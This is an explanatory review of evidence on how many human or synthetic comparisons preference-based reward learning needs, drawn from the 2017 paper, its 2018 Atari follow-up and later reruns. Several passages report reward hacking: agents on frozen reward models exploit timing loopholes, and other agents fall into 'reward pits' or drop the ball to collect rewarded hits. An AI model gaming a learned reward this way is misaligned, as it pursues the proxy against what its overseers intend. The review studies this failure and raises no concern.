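People may respond differently from a program to pairs of clips on which the reward models disagree. The models can disagree because the clips are confusing, and a person may then answer "can't tell" or make a mistake. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) provides a little evidence from human judges. It collected 100 comparisons from each of six people on a maze task, then trained agents on 15 comparisons chosen either at random or by disagreement. Random choice did slightly better when the 15 came from one person's answers, and slightly worse when they came from all 600. The differences were small, and 15 comparisons are far fewer than any 2017 budget.

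It is harder to tell what the three reward models contributed apart from choosing pairs. The single-model variant also used random pairs, because one model gives no disagreement to measure. It should therefore be compared with the variant that kept three models and chose pairs at random, not with the full method. The paper's text doesn't discuss the difference between these two variants. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random selection because choosing pairs the models disagreed on brought no improvement and slowed down the reward model's updates.

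The paper's text doesn't discuss the effect of removing L2 regularization either. That variant used only dropout, which was already part of the Atari reward models. The appendix doesn't mention dropout for the robots, so it isn't clear whether the researchers added it for this test or trained those networks without any regularization.

Disputed pairs hurt on some tasks, so the published budgets are not minimums, even for this method. The runs with human judges used the same selection rule, and random pairs might have achieved the same results on those tasks with fewer than 700 or 5,500 comparisons. The 2017 method also kept training the same reward model as answers came in. Clarke found that retraining it from scratch after each batch reduced the number of comparisons needed on CartPole, with both random and disputed pairs.

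## The 2018 Atari follow-up with up to 6,800 comparisons

The closest large-scale retest of the 2017 Atari experiments was a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, including Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who had also co-written the 2017 paper. The researchers again hid the score from their agents, but they gave most of them recordings of an expert game tester playing. One condition left out these demonstrations and so retested the 2017 method.

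### Nine games and four budgets

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The researchers dropped Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent exploring at random rarely scores.

The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million timesteps at a falling rate. The other three budgets divided this schedule by two, four and six. At the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the budgets took this long:

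| Comparisons | Initial batch | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 9 h 4 min |
| 3,400 | 250 | 4 h 32 min |
| 1,700 | 125 | 2 h 16 min |
| 1,133 | 83 | 1 h 31 min |

The rate works out to 4.8 seconds per comparison, near the slow end of the range reported in 2017. Labeling all 6,800 comparisons therefore took about nine hours, compared with five to seven for a game in the 2017 experiments. Each condition with synthetic comparisons had three runs per game.

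In the condition without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy with DQN instead of A2C. They describe this as the only change to the 2017 setup, but their appendix lists several others. They used one reward model instead of three and picked pairs of clips at random. They kept every answer, while the 2017 Atari runs trained on only the latest 3,000. They also trained the reward model at ten times the 2017 rate, processing 6,250 batches of 16 answers after every 100,000 timesteps of play, or one answer per timestep.

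DQN also uses the reward model differently. It stores the last million timesteps of play and learns from them repeatedly, recalculating the rewards with the current reward model each time. A new human comparison can therefore change what the agent learns from old play, while A2C learns only from fresh play. For these reasons, a difference between the 2017 and 2018 scores doesn't necessarily come from DQN alone, and certainly not from the number of comparisons alone.

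### What DQN agents scored without demonstrations

A low score can mean that the reward model is poor or that the algorithm plays the game badly even with the true reward. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), whose demonstrations the 2018 team reused, reports scores for a similar version of DQN trained on the true reward. The table shows these scores beside the results with synthetic comparisons to help distinguish the two causes.

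| Game | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | A2C in 2017, 5,500 comparisons | DQN on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,401 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 275 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,200 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 13,000 | 20,694 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,863 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because its scores are averages over each agent's best 3 million steps and training compressed large rewards to a logarithmic scale.

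Enduro changed the most. DQN agents scored 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons, while the 2017 agents had scored nothing with 5,500, so a shortage of comparisons did not cause the earlier failure. The more likely cause is that A3C does poorly on this game even when trained on the true reward. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, reports a score of −82.5 for A3C on Enduro and scores between 476 and 2,077 for several versions of DQN. Those tests started each game from a point in a person's play. Random play scores −81.8 with the same kind of start, according to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), so A3C did no better than chance. Random play scores 0 when games start normally, the same score the 2017 agents got with synthetic comparisons.

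The reward model for Enduro had a high loss, more than four times the lowest value possible for that set of answers. The synthetic judge almost never declared a tie, since a slightly faster car earns slightly more points, and the model could not predict which of two nearly identical clips would win. But it learned to recognize major events, such as crashes, and Ibarz and colleagues found that its predictions followed the score closely. A reward model can therefore get many comparisons wrong and still train an agent to play well.

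Breakout scores also improved, from 20 to 100. It's harder to credit DQN for this, because A3C scores higher on Breakout when both train on the true reward (682 in the 2016 tests, against 304 for the original DQN). The extra training of the reward model or DQN's reuse of old experience may have helped. Luck may also have played a part, because scores varied widely depending on whether an agent discovered that it could earn many points by tunneling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

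BeamRider and Q*bert got worse, probably for different reasons. In BeamRider the algorithm accounts for much of the drop, since this kind of DQN reached only 5,401 with the true reward, about half of what A2C had achieved from comparisons. In Q*bert it scored 20,694 with the true reward but only 5,800 from 6,800 comparisons, so it was capable of far more than it learned from them. Ibarz and colleagues offer a general explanation that fits this game: if an agent explores at random, its clips are much alike, and a judge who sees only those clips can give it little information.

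In both games, agents also did worse with 6,800 comparisons than with 3,400, by 25% in BeamRider and 26% in Q*bert. The paper doesn't explain these drops, and with three runs per condition they could easily be chance. Extra correct answers shouldn't make a reward model worse, so the simplest reading is that something other than the number of comparisons was limiting these agents. Doubling the number of comparisons clearly helped only in Breakout. It made no difference in Pong, and the gains of 14% in Enduro and 25% in Seaquest were no larger in proportion than the losses in BeamRider and Q*bert.

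Agents trained on comparisons alone achieved even less in the three added games. They made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and more comparisons didn't help in Hero. Again the comparisons weren't the main obstacle, since an agent that never reaches anything worth rewarding can't learn to seek it from either human judgments or the game score. With the true reward, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* reports 0.1 points for DQN on Montezuma's Revenge and 154 on Private Eye, where the human player scored over 70,000.

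### How much time demonstrations saved

In the other conditions, the agent first learned to copy the tester and then trained on the reward model, with the recordings still in its memory. Ibarz and colleagues report that this typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

At 15 timesteps a second, the demonstrations took between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q*bert) to record. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone, using about three hours of human work instead of nine. The hours aren't quite equivalent, because only the demonstrations required an expert player. In Enduro, where the tester played worse than the trained agents, demonstrations lowered the score.

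Some runs also used the recordings to create comparisons that the judge didn't have to answer. The software paired each clip in the initial batch with a clip of the tester and labeled the tester's clip as better. When the judge answered the full 6,800 comparisons, this added 1,000 more, so the reward model learned from 7,800. The extra comparisons helped in the three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the tester never tunneled behind the wall.

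Ibarz and colleagues compared these agents with ones that had the same demonstrations and trained on the true reward:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 | Higher |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |
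| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |

Measuring agents trained on human comparisons against agents trained on the true reward shows whether 6,800 comparisons can stand in for a score. They could in two games, and they got roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the way there in four others. The researchers object that the test is uneven, since the judge saw less than 1% of the agent's experience and the true-reward agents got a reward at every step. That objection is fair if the question is instead which method makes better use of information.

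Seaquest shows one way the substitute can fail. The agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface for air. The synthetic judge applied a small penalty when the game ended, but an agent that stayed down could more than offset it by using the extra time to shoot enemies. Surfacing with a full load of divers is worth a lot of points, but comparisons don't convey the size of a reward well. A 10-point clip loses to both an 11-point clip and a 100-point clip, and the recorded answer is the same. The reward model can learn how much bigger the 100 is only if the comparisons also include clips with values in between.

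### The runs with human judges

All the human runs in 2018 used demonstrations, so none of them directly repeated the 2017 Atari runs with human judges. The 2018 judges were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning, and they worked with budgets of 6,800 and 3,400 comparisons per game. If both budgets covered all nine games, the contractors made 91,800 comparisons, or about 122 hours of work. As in 2017, the human runs were not repeated, so Ibarz and colleagues had only one for each game at the full budget.

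The contractors also gave feedback less often than the synthetic judge, about every six hours, or 1.2 million timesteps, rather than every 100,000 timesteps. At that pace, a full run would take about ten days and include some 42 sessions. After the initial batch, a session would average 150 comparisons, or 12 minutes of work. Nine hours of judging would therefore require someone to be available several times a day for more than a week.

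Human comparisons gave similar results to synthetic ones in most games. Human feedback worked better only in BeamRider, probably because people rewarded helpful intermediate steps. It worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Agents learned Pong from very few synthetic comparisons in every condition, but with human judges the score rose significantly between 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons. A budget based on synthetic comparisons would therefore have been far too low for human judges in Pong.

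A reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues was most concerned about its reliance on synthetic comparisons. The reviewer thought human answers nearly always did worse, and couldn't tell whether the people involved were inexperienced or whether people in general are bad at giving this kind of feedback. The published version lists three causes of the worse performance, which partly answers the question.

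The contractors made errors in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to synthetic comparisons, the errors did little harm in most games but serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips should be ties. If 95% of 6,800 pairs contained no points, only 340 comparisons would carry information about the score. A judge who wrongly picked a winner in 5% of the other 6,460 would add 323 false preferences, almost as many as the true ones. In a game where most pairs have a real winner, a large majority of the answers would still be correct at the same error rate.

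The paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game score, some of the 5% to 10% were deliberate choices by people who cared about something other than the score.

In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned to give high reward for hits, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The 2017 instructions by Christiano and colleagues may have encouraged this preference in Breakout, since they put "hit the ball with the paddle" first, before breaking blocks. The 2018 contractors worked under the same general rule of judging only what the clip shows. The Pong guide, however, described the goal as getting the ball past the opponent, so contractors who had read it would have added the preference for hits themselves.

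Shaping the agent's behavior through human feedback backfired in Montezuma's Revenge. People punished the agent for dying, although dying doesn't lower the score, and it learned to avoid danger by doing very little. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same useless behavior. In the 2017 Enduro experiment, by contrast, rewarding progress toward passing cars had helped.

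For example, suppose a judge prefers clips in which the agent walks toward a ladder. If the reward model gives 1 point for each step toward the ladder and 0 for each step back, the agent can walk back and forth and earn a point on every other step. Subtracting a point for each step back would remove this gain. But a judge who only sees clips of under two seconds has little reason to think about this, since each approach to the ladder looks like progress. In Enduro, the rewarded behavior was getting past traffic, which is close to what the score measures, so the agent had less opportunity to earn reward without raising its score.

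The 2018 results therefore weaken one of the more encouraging findings from 2017. People supplied useful shaping for Ant and Enduro, and probably for BeamRider, but nobody could have predicted from those cases that shaping would hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. More human comparisons wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, because if a judge wants something different from the score, further answers from that judge make the reward model better at predicting the judge's preferences rather than the score.

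### Training new agents on a finished reward model

In all the results so far, the reward model kept changing while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could be used to train an agent without further updates. For each game, they took the reward model from the best run with the full synthetic budget, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have learned more easily, since its reward model was good from the first step.

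The agent didn't do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the score collapsed.

The researchers trace such loopholes to timing. The model's total usually matched the score well over 1,000 timesteps, but less closely over 25. For example, a model might predict the reward for picking up an object a moment too early, while the agent is still approaching. This does no harm during normal training, because an agent that approaches the object usually picks it up. But a new agent may learn to approach, turn around and approach again, collecting the predicted reward each time without touching the object.

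With continued feedback, the judge can correct such a trick once it appears in the clips. In some of the ordinary runs, scores dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models. So some of the comparisons go toward correcting errors that one agent finds, and a different agent may find others.

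*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which appeared the same month as the follow-up, sets out a research program based on this method and reprints the result as its example of an agent gaming a reward model. It says the method's greatest weakness may be that it is unclear whether better reward models can prevent such gaming in practice. It also lists as an advantage that researchers can plug in a more capable agent later, though the frozen-reward test suggests that a new agent may need new comparisons.

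### The same failure in a simulated robot

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models have fewer loopholes in a robot task than in Atari, where they have to learn from images. They used HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from the 2017 experiments, whose true reward was essentially a linear function of numbers the network could read directly. They trained with 2,000 synthetic comparisons, nearly three times the 2017 budget, and a newer learning algorithm.

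The researchers varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million timesteps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they completed ten runs, froze the resulting reward models and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agents longer raised their scores but lowered those of the new agents.

McKinney and colleagues found a likely reason in the clips. In a training run of 8 million timesteps, the agent soon runs well, so nearly all the clips the judge compares show fast running. The reward model becomes good at telling fast from faster but gets few examples of a robot going from a stumble to a run. The original agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent needs it right away because it starts by flailing at random. In a training run of 1 million timesteps, the clips covered slow and fast movement more evenly.

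The 2017 robot experiments may have been less exposed to this problem. A quarter of their comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rate of comparisons fell over time, while the 2023 experiments spread comparisons evenly. The 2017 Atari runs look more vulnerable because their comparisons of random play were discarded partway through.

McKinney and colleagues also tested averaging several reward models, in a small grid world where the agent earns reward by staying in one of two rooms. With a single model, some new agents earned almost no true reward because they went to places in the other room where the model had few comparisons and happened to predict a high reward. With five models averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the models rarely made the same error. The original agents did equally well either way. The 2017 ablation study measured only the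 original agents, so it couldn't have detected such a benefit. The 2018 team used only one network, which may have made its frozen models easier to exploit, though nobody tested that.

These environments are simple, and in a second grid world longer training didn't hurt the new agents. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have other causes.

They nevertheless argue that, in general, if a learned reward can train only the agent it was learned with, the method should be described as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward function as an aid. Someone who wants one agent for one environment can keep the agent and discard the reward model without losing anything.

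By that standard, the 2017 budgets are the amounts of feedback used to train one agent. Christiano and colleagues judged success by the true reward their agents earned, and they report no tests of the finished reward models on new agents. In their experiments, 700 comparisons taught a robot to run, but this doesn't show that 700 were enough to learn the reward for running. The evidence is somewhat better for the six Atari games that both studies used, since the new agents trained in 2018 did not collapse in any of them. However, those reward models were trained on 6,800 error-free answers, and each was the best of three.

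## Independent reimplementations and reruns

The 2018 follow-up shared authors with the 2017 paper, so it was not an independent check. Outsiders had to write their own versions because the original code was not available. Every version changed something, so a different result may come from the change rather than from an error in the original numbers.

### Pong and Enduro, rebuilt by one person

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the Atari version of the method as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). The reproduction reached three milestones:

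| Task | Judge | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot to the middle of a square | Program | About 1 hour (150,000 timesteps) |
| Pong | Program | About 13 hours (20 million timesteps) |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | Person | About 2.5 hours |

The Enduro run began with 500 comparisons of random play, which took about an hour. The reward model trained on them for half an hour, and then the policy trained for an hour while the person kept making comparisons. The first batch took about 7 seconds per comparison, slower than the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues reported. Rahtz gives no total, but at the same pace in the last hour, the person would have made about 1,000 comparisons in two hours, compared with about 1,300 in the 2017 run.

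Rahtz's version of the task was easier in one respect, because a time limit prevented the changes in weather, and so in background, that had confused the 2017 agent. The judge could also watch the agent's last full episode in a second window, while the 2017 interface showed only the two clips.

Rahtz noticed that the comparisons in Enduro covered nearly every position the car could have on the track. The reward model may therefore have memorized which positions the judge liked, without learning anything more general. If so, about 1,000 comparisons were enough because this task contains few situations, and a more varied task could need many more.

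Like the 2017 Atari runs, Rahtz's runs used the A2C algorithm, four possible answers, and an initial batch of 500 comparisons, with 200 passes through it before the policy started training. Rahtz left out the ensemble of reward models, the falling rate of questions and the L2 penalty on large weights. Early tests had suggested that training succeeded more often with random pairs of clips than with disputed ones, which agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues found. The three milestones show that the method can work without these parts, but not whether the parts would have reduced the number of comparisons.

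Rahtz also left out the allowance for 10% random answers, because there seemed to be no way to add it that would affect training. The form used in the imitation library does affect training. Let P be the probability that the reward model gave to the clip the judge chose. The strength with which the answer pushes the two predicted totals apart is

$$\text{without the allowance: } 1-P \qquad\qquad \text{with it: } \frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.05+0.9\,P}$$

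When P is 0.5, the value is 0.50 without the allowance and 0.45 with it, so the allowance makes little difference. When P is 0.01, the value falls from 0.99 to 0.15. The allowance therefore greatly reduces the effect of an answer that contradicts a confident prediction, which helps if the judge made a mistake but hurts if the model was wrong. Rahtz's two synthetic runs contained no judging mistakes.

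In Pong, Rahtz saw signs that the reward model gave a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the program that answered the comparisons used only the score. Hits often come shortly before points, so they would appear in many winning clips. Christiano and colleagues suggested this kind of reward shaping to explain why 1,400 synthetic comparisons slightly beat the true reward on the robot tasks. Rahtz formed this impression by watching a graph of predicted rewards, so it makes the explanation only a little more plausible.

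### Eight months of debugging

Rahtz expected the project to take three months, and it took eight. Getting the method to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version of the code. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, about 34 times the $25 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for one Atari run. Part of the difference is money spent finding out what works, which the published estimate leaves out.

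One bug delayed the project for a couple of months. Rahtz had normalized the screen images (put their values on a standard scale) for the policy but not for the reward model. The reward model still predicted the judge's answers accurately, which hid the problem. Rahtz found the cause only after looking closely at the predicted rewards.

A second problem was that Rahtz's code applied dropout inconsistently, switching off different parts of the reward model for the two clips in a pair. Correcting this stopped the agent from learning, but the reward model's accuracy again looked the same. Researchers who monitor only how well their reward model predicts answers could miss both kinds of failure and wrongly conclude that they need more comparisons.

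When Rahtz returned to the moving dot to write a final test, only one of three new copies of a run that had worked before succeeded. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 1% to 91%. But the failures do show that settings can work once and fail on the next attempt. Each 2017 result with human judges also came from a single run.

Rahtz did not retest the results for the seven Atari games. Pong was the only one of those games in which Rahtz trained an agent toward the ordinary goal. That run used synthetic comparisons, and Rahtz does not report their total. The Enduro run repeated one of the three new behaviors under easier conditions. The work is good evidence that someone outside the two laboratories could make the general method work, but weak evidence about the figure of 5,500.

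### How much runs differ by chance

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had already measured such differences in ordinary reinforcement learning. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they trained ten agents on Half-Cheetah with TRPO, the algorithm used for the 2017 robot tasks, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Someone who didn't know the settings were identical could have concluded that one group had used a better algorithm.

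Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but doesn't measure how often. An earlier paper by Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), reports exactly the same test statistic for Half-Cheetah. Three people worked on both papers, so the papers probably describe the same experiment and don't support each other independently. The earlier paper also reports no significant difference between the two groups on Hopper, and it recommends averaging more than five runs.

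Henderson and colleagues also give average scores and 95% confidence intervals for TRPO on four of the robots from the 2017 experiments, trained on the true reward. If each interval comes from five runs, it implies how widely single runs vary around their average (their standard deviation, s). Two averages of five runs would then have to differ by about

$$2.31 \times s \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.46\,s$$

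to be significantly different at the usual 5% level.

| Robot | Average score | 95% interval | Variation between single runs (s) | Gap needed between two five-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,965 | 2,854 to 3,076 | 4% | 6% |
| Walker | 3,072 | 2,957 to 3,183 | 4% | 6% |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,255 | 999 to 1,464 | 21% | 31% |
| Swimmer | 214 | 141 to 287 | 39% | 57% |

Christiano and colleagues based their claim that 700 synthetic comparisons nearly matched the true reward on averages of five runs. By these estimates, five runs are enough to check the claim on Hopper and Walker. On Swimmer, agents trained on comparisons could have scored half as much as agents trained on the true reward without the difference being significant. The single runs with human judges are even harder to interpret. The estimates are also optimistic, because Christiano and colleagues found that results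 varied more when agents trained on a learned reward than on the true one.

Scores depend on the code as well as the random seed. Henderson and colleagues tested three public implementations of TRPO on Half-Cheetah with policy networks of the same size. After 2 million timesteps, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Anyone who rebuilds the 2017 method from its description could therefore get a very different score for reasons unrelated to human feedback. A fair retest has to compare agents trained on human feedback with agents trained on the true reward using the same code.

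Averaging three or five runs was normal in 2017. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. *Let's Play Again* (2019), which studies Atari agents, adds that choosing which seeds to report can bias the results. How much results vary with the seed depends on the task. In *GzDRL* (2026), final scores on a hovering task varied by 7% across five runs with different seeds, while five runs with the same seed were identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns against treating a single lucky seed as evidence.

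### RL-Teacher and a crowdsourced flip

In August 2017, two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a simplified version that others could build on for the robot tasks. It has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the learning algorithms. Its documentation credits Christiano and Amodei with the design, so RL-Teacher itself is not independent of the original work.

The sample command for human feedback in *rl-teacher* trains the robot arm Reacher and requests 175 comparisons before learning begins. The 2017 robot runs with 700 comparisons also started with 175, or 25% of the total. But the command then requests another comparison every few seconds, with no limit on the total. A second example trains a version of Hopper on 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the largest number in the 2017 robot experiments.

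RL-Teacher's documentation shows learning curves and videos but no final scores. The videos, all labeled as cherry-picked, include a Hopper doing a backflip, a Walker dancing ballet and a Cheetah tap dancing. They show the code's best results, but not how many comparisons or attempts each trick took. RL-Teacher is therefore most useful as a tool for someone else to run a retest.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, the crowdsourcing company Toloka describes training Hopper to flip with 9,000 comparisons from paid workers, ten times the number used for the 2017 backflip. Toloka recommends giving each pair to three to five workers and taking the majority answer, which would bring the total to between 27,000 and 45,000 individual judgments. The run used random pairs, a single reward model and a newer policy algorithm, and workers could not answer "tie".

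The post shows the result in a video and gives no measurements. It doesn't mention an attempt with fewer comparisons, so the run isn't evidence that 900 are too few. The run does suggest that workers with written instructions can teach a flip. The 2017 experiments didn't test this, because the researchers judged the backflip clips themselves.

### The 2020 rerun with 700 and 1,400 comparisons

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* most closely matches the original budgets for the robot tasks. Cao, Wong and Lin developed a method in which the judge indicates how much better one clip is than the other. As a baseline, they ran the 2017 method with 700 and 1,400 comparisons on Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant.

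The comparisons probably came from a program, although the paper calls them human inputs. Its method section describes a synthetic oracle that imitates a person by immediately choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The paper also assumes one second per answer in estimating the time its new method saves, whereas the 2017 contractors took three to five seconds. The general improvement from 700 to 1,400 comparisons in this study was therefore probably measured with synthetic comparisons.

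The text gives approximate scores for the baseline only at 1,400 comparisons:

| Robot | 2017 method, 1,400 comparisons | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 300 | 150 |
| Walker | About 500 points higher than with the true reward | Not stated |
| Cheetah | 3,000 to 3,500 | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Hopper | Similar | Similar |
| Ant | Not stated | Not stated |

In these results, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward on four robots, as Christiano and colleagues had found. The large advantage on Swimmer may partly reflect an unusually weak baseline. Both groups of agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO, and in tests by Henderson and colleagues, PPO averaged 107 on Swimmer while TRPO averaged 214.

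It is also unclear which rewards the researchers used. According to the paper, Cheetah earns at most 1 point per timestep, which would limit its score to 1,000 in a standard episode of 1,000 timesteps, but the reported scores are three to four times as high. Swimmer's goal in the paper is to touch a random target, while the 2017 Swimmer had to move to the right. The researchers may have used the standard rewards and described different ones, but even then, readers can't tell whether episodes ended when a robot fell, a rule that Christiano and colleagues had removed.

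The rerun used the same budgets as the 2017 experiments, five of the same eight robots and the same formula for learning from comparisons, but it used a different policy algorithm and chose pairs of clips at random. It is a partial test of the original numbers, and it supports the result for 1,400 synthetic comparisons. It provides much less evidence about 700 comparisons, for which the text gives no scores, and no reliable evidence about human judges.

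### The method with PPO in place of TRPO

Later researchers usually compare their methods with a version of the 2017 method called Preference PPO, or PrefPPO. It learns the reward in the same way, including the selection of pairs that the reward predictors disagree on, but trains the policy with PPO. Like TRPO, PPO keeps the policy from changing too much at once, but it is simpler to compute. It removes the incentive to change any action's probability beyond a set limit in one update.

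Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced this baseline, PrefPPO, in *PEBBLE* to compare it with their own method, also called PEBBLE. They tested both methods on making Cheetah run and making Walker and the four-legged Quadruped walk, with ten runs per condition. A program judged the comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, twice the 2017 robot budget, PEBBLE matched its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, but PrefPPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

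The tasks in this experiment differed from those used in 2017. They came from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots with its own bodies and rewards. Both collections include robots named Cheetah and Walker, but the number of comparisons that is enough for one Walker may not be enough for the other. The experiment therefore shows that the 2017 finding, that 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward, doesn't extend to walking and running robots in general. It doesn't refute that finding for the 2017 tasks.

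Part of PrefPPO's shortfall came from its earliest clips, which came from untrained agents. Its results on Walker and Quadruped improved when the researchers let the agents explore without feedback first, as PEBBLE agents do. The 2017 robot runs may have had the same weakness, since their first batch of clips also came from untrained robots.

PEBBLE's developers also judged some clips themselves. An agent trained on the true reward for Walker got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the team trained a Walker that used both legs. For agents trained on 2017-style comparisons, the true reward score could likewise fail to reflect what the human answers contributed, since a natural walk may score no higher than an odd one.

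### Simulated judges that make mistakes

A program that always picks the better clip makes a method look better than it would with people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore tested PrefPPO and PEBBLE with six simulated judges:

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, favoring the better clip more strongly as the gap widens |
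| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The stochastic judge applies the 2017 preference formula to the true reward. It picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The myopic judge multiplies the weight of each timestep by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a clip of 50 timesteps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

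The tasks were Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks: pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. For the two walking robots, PrefPPO received 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons and PEBBLE received 500, 1,000 or 2,000. The arm tasks required far more, with PEBBLE receiving 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons for each, 14 to 29 times the 2017 robot budget.

Lee and colleagues divide each method's score by the score of the same algorithm trained on the true reward, so 1 means equal performance. They present the results as charts of ten runs per condition, without a table. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, and by a large margin on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with judges whose answers were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic judge and the judge that made mistakes.

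This result is less encouraging than the 2018 Atari test, in which adding errors at a human rate did little harm in most games. The mistake judge erred 10% of the time, the upper end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues had measured in human answers. That is also twice the 5% error rate that the 2017 method allows for on the clearest pairs.

Lee and colleagues tried to protect PEBBLE from errors with a correction that they attribute to the 2017 paper, and found little benefit. Unlike the correction in the imitation library, theirs changes the recorded answer from 1 to 0.95 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The push from an answer is therefore 0.95 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that answer. When P is 0.01, the push is 0.94, while imitation's correction reduces it to 0.15. The weak result therefore doesn't show that the 2017 allowance for errors is useless.

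On Quadruped, the judges that could declare a tie or decline to answer produced better agents than the oracle, which had to pick a winner even when the clips were almost equal. The 2017 interface offered people both options, but the 2017 synthetic judge declared a tie only when the totals were exactly equal, which would almost never happen with robots. The 2017 synthetic results may therefore slightly understate what the method can do with a more sensible judge.

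In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tested the timing of questions, though only with PEBBLE. They compared a constant rate with a falling rate, like the one used in 2017, and a rising rate, keeping the total number of questions the same. None of the three had a large advantage in most environments. This fits Rahtz's success with a constant rate and suggests that the exact schedule matters less than continuing to ask questions throughout training.

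PrefPPO in B-Pref differs from the 2017 method in more than its use of PPO. It added the initial exploration phase from PEBBLE, used larger reward models with three layers of 256 units, and limited their outputs to a fixed range. None of the tasks or budgets were the original ones. The experiments test the general method under more realistic conditions. The team that compared PrefPPO with PEBBLE included PEBBLE's developers, although they tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each environment.

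### From 49 to 15,000 comparisons

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested PrefPPO over the widest range of budgets. In the paper's own method, a language model writes reward formulas and improves them using 49 comparisons in which a person chooses between videos. For the baselines, including PrefPPO, a program judged 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a simulator that runs many robots at once.

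The table shows PrefPPO's scores on six of the tasks. The last column gives the scores of Eureka, another method in which a language model writes the reward formula. Eureka has access to the task score, so its scores indicate what an agent can achieve.

| Task | 49 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Running (Ant) | 0.74 | 0.17 | 4.46 | 4.63 | 10.86 |
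| Running (Humanoid) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 9.06 |
| Hovering (0 is perfect) | −1.07 | −0.96 | −0.49 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
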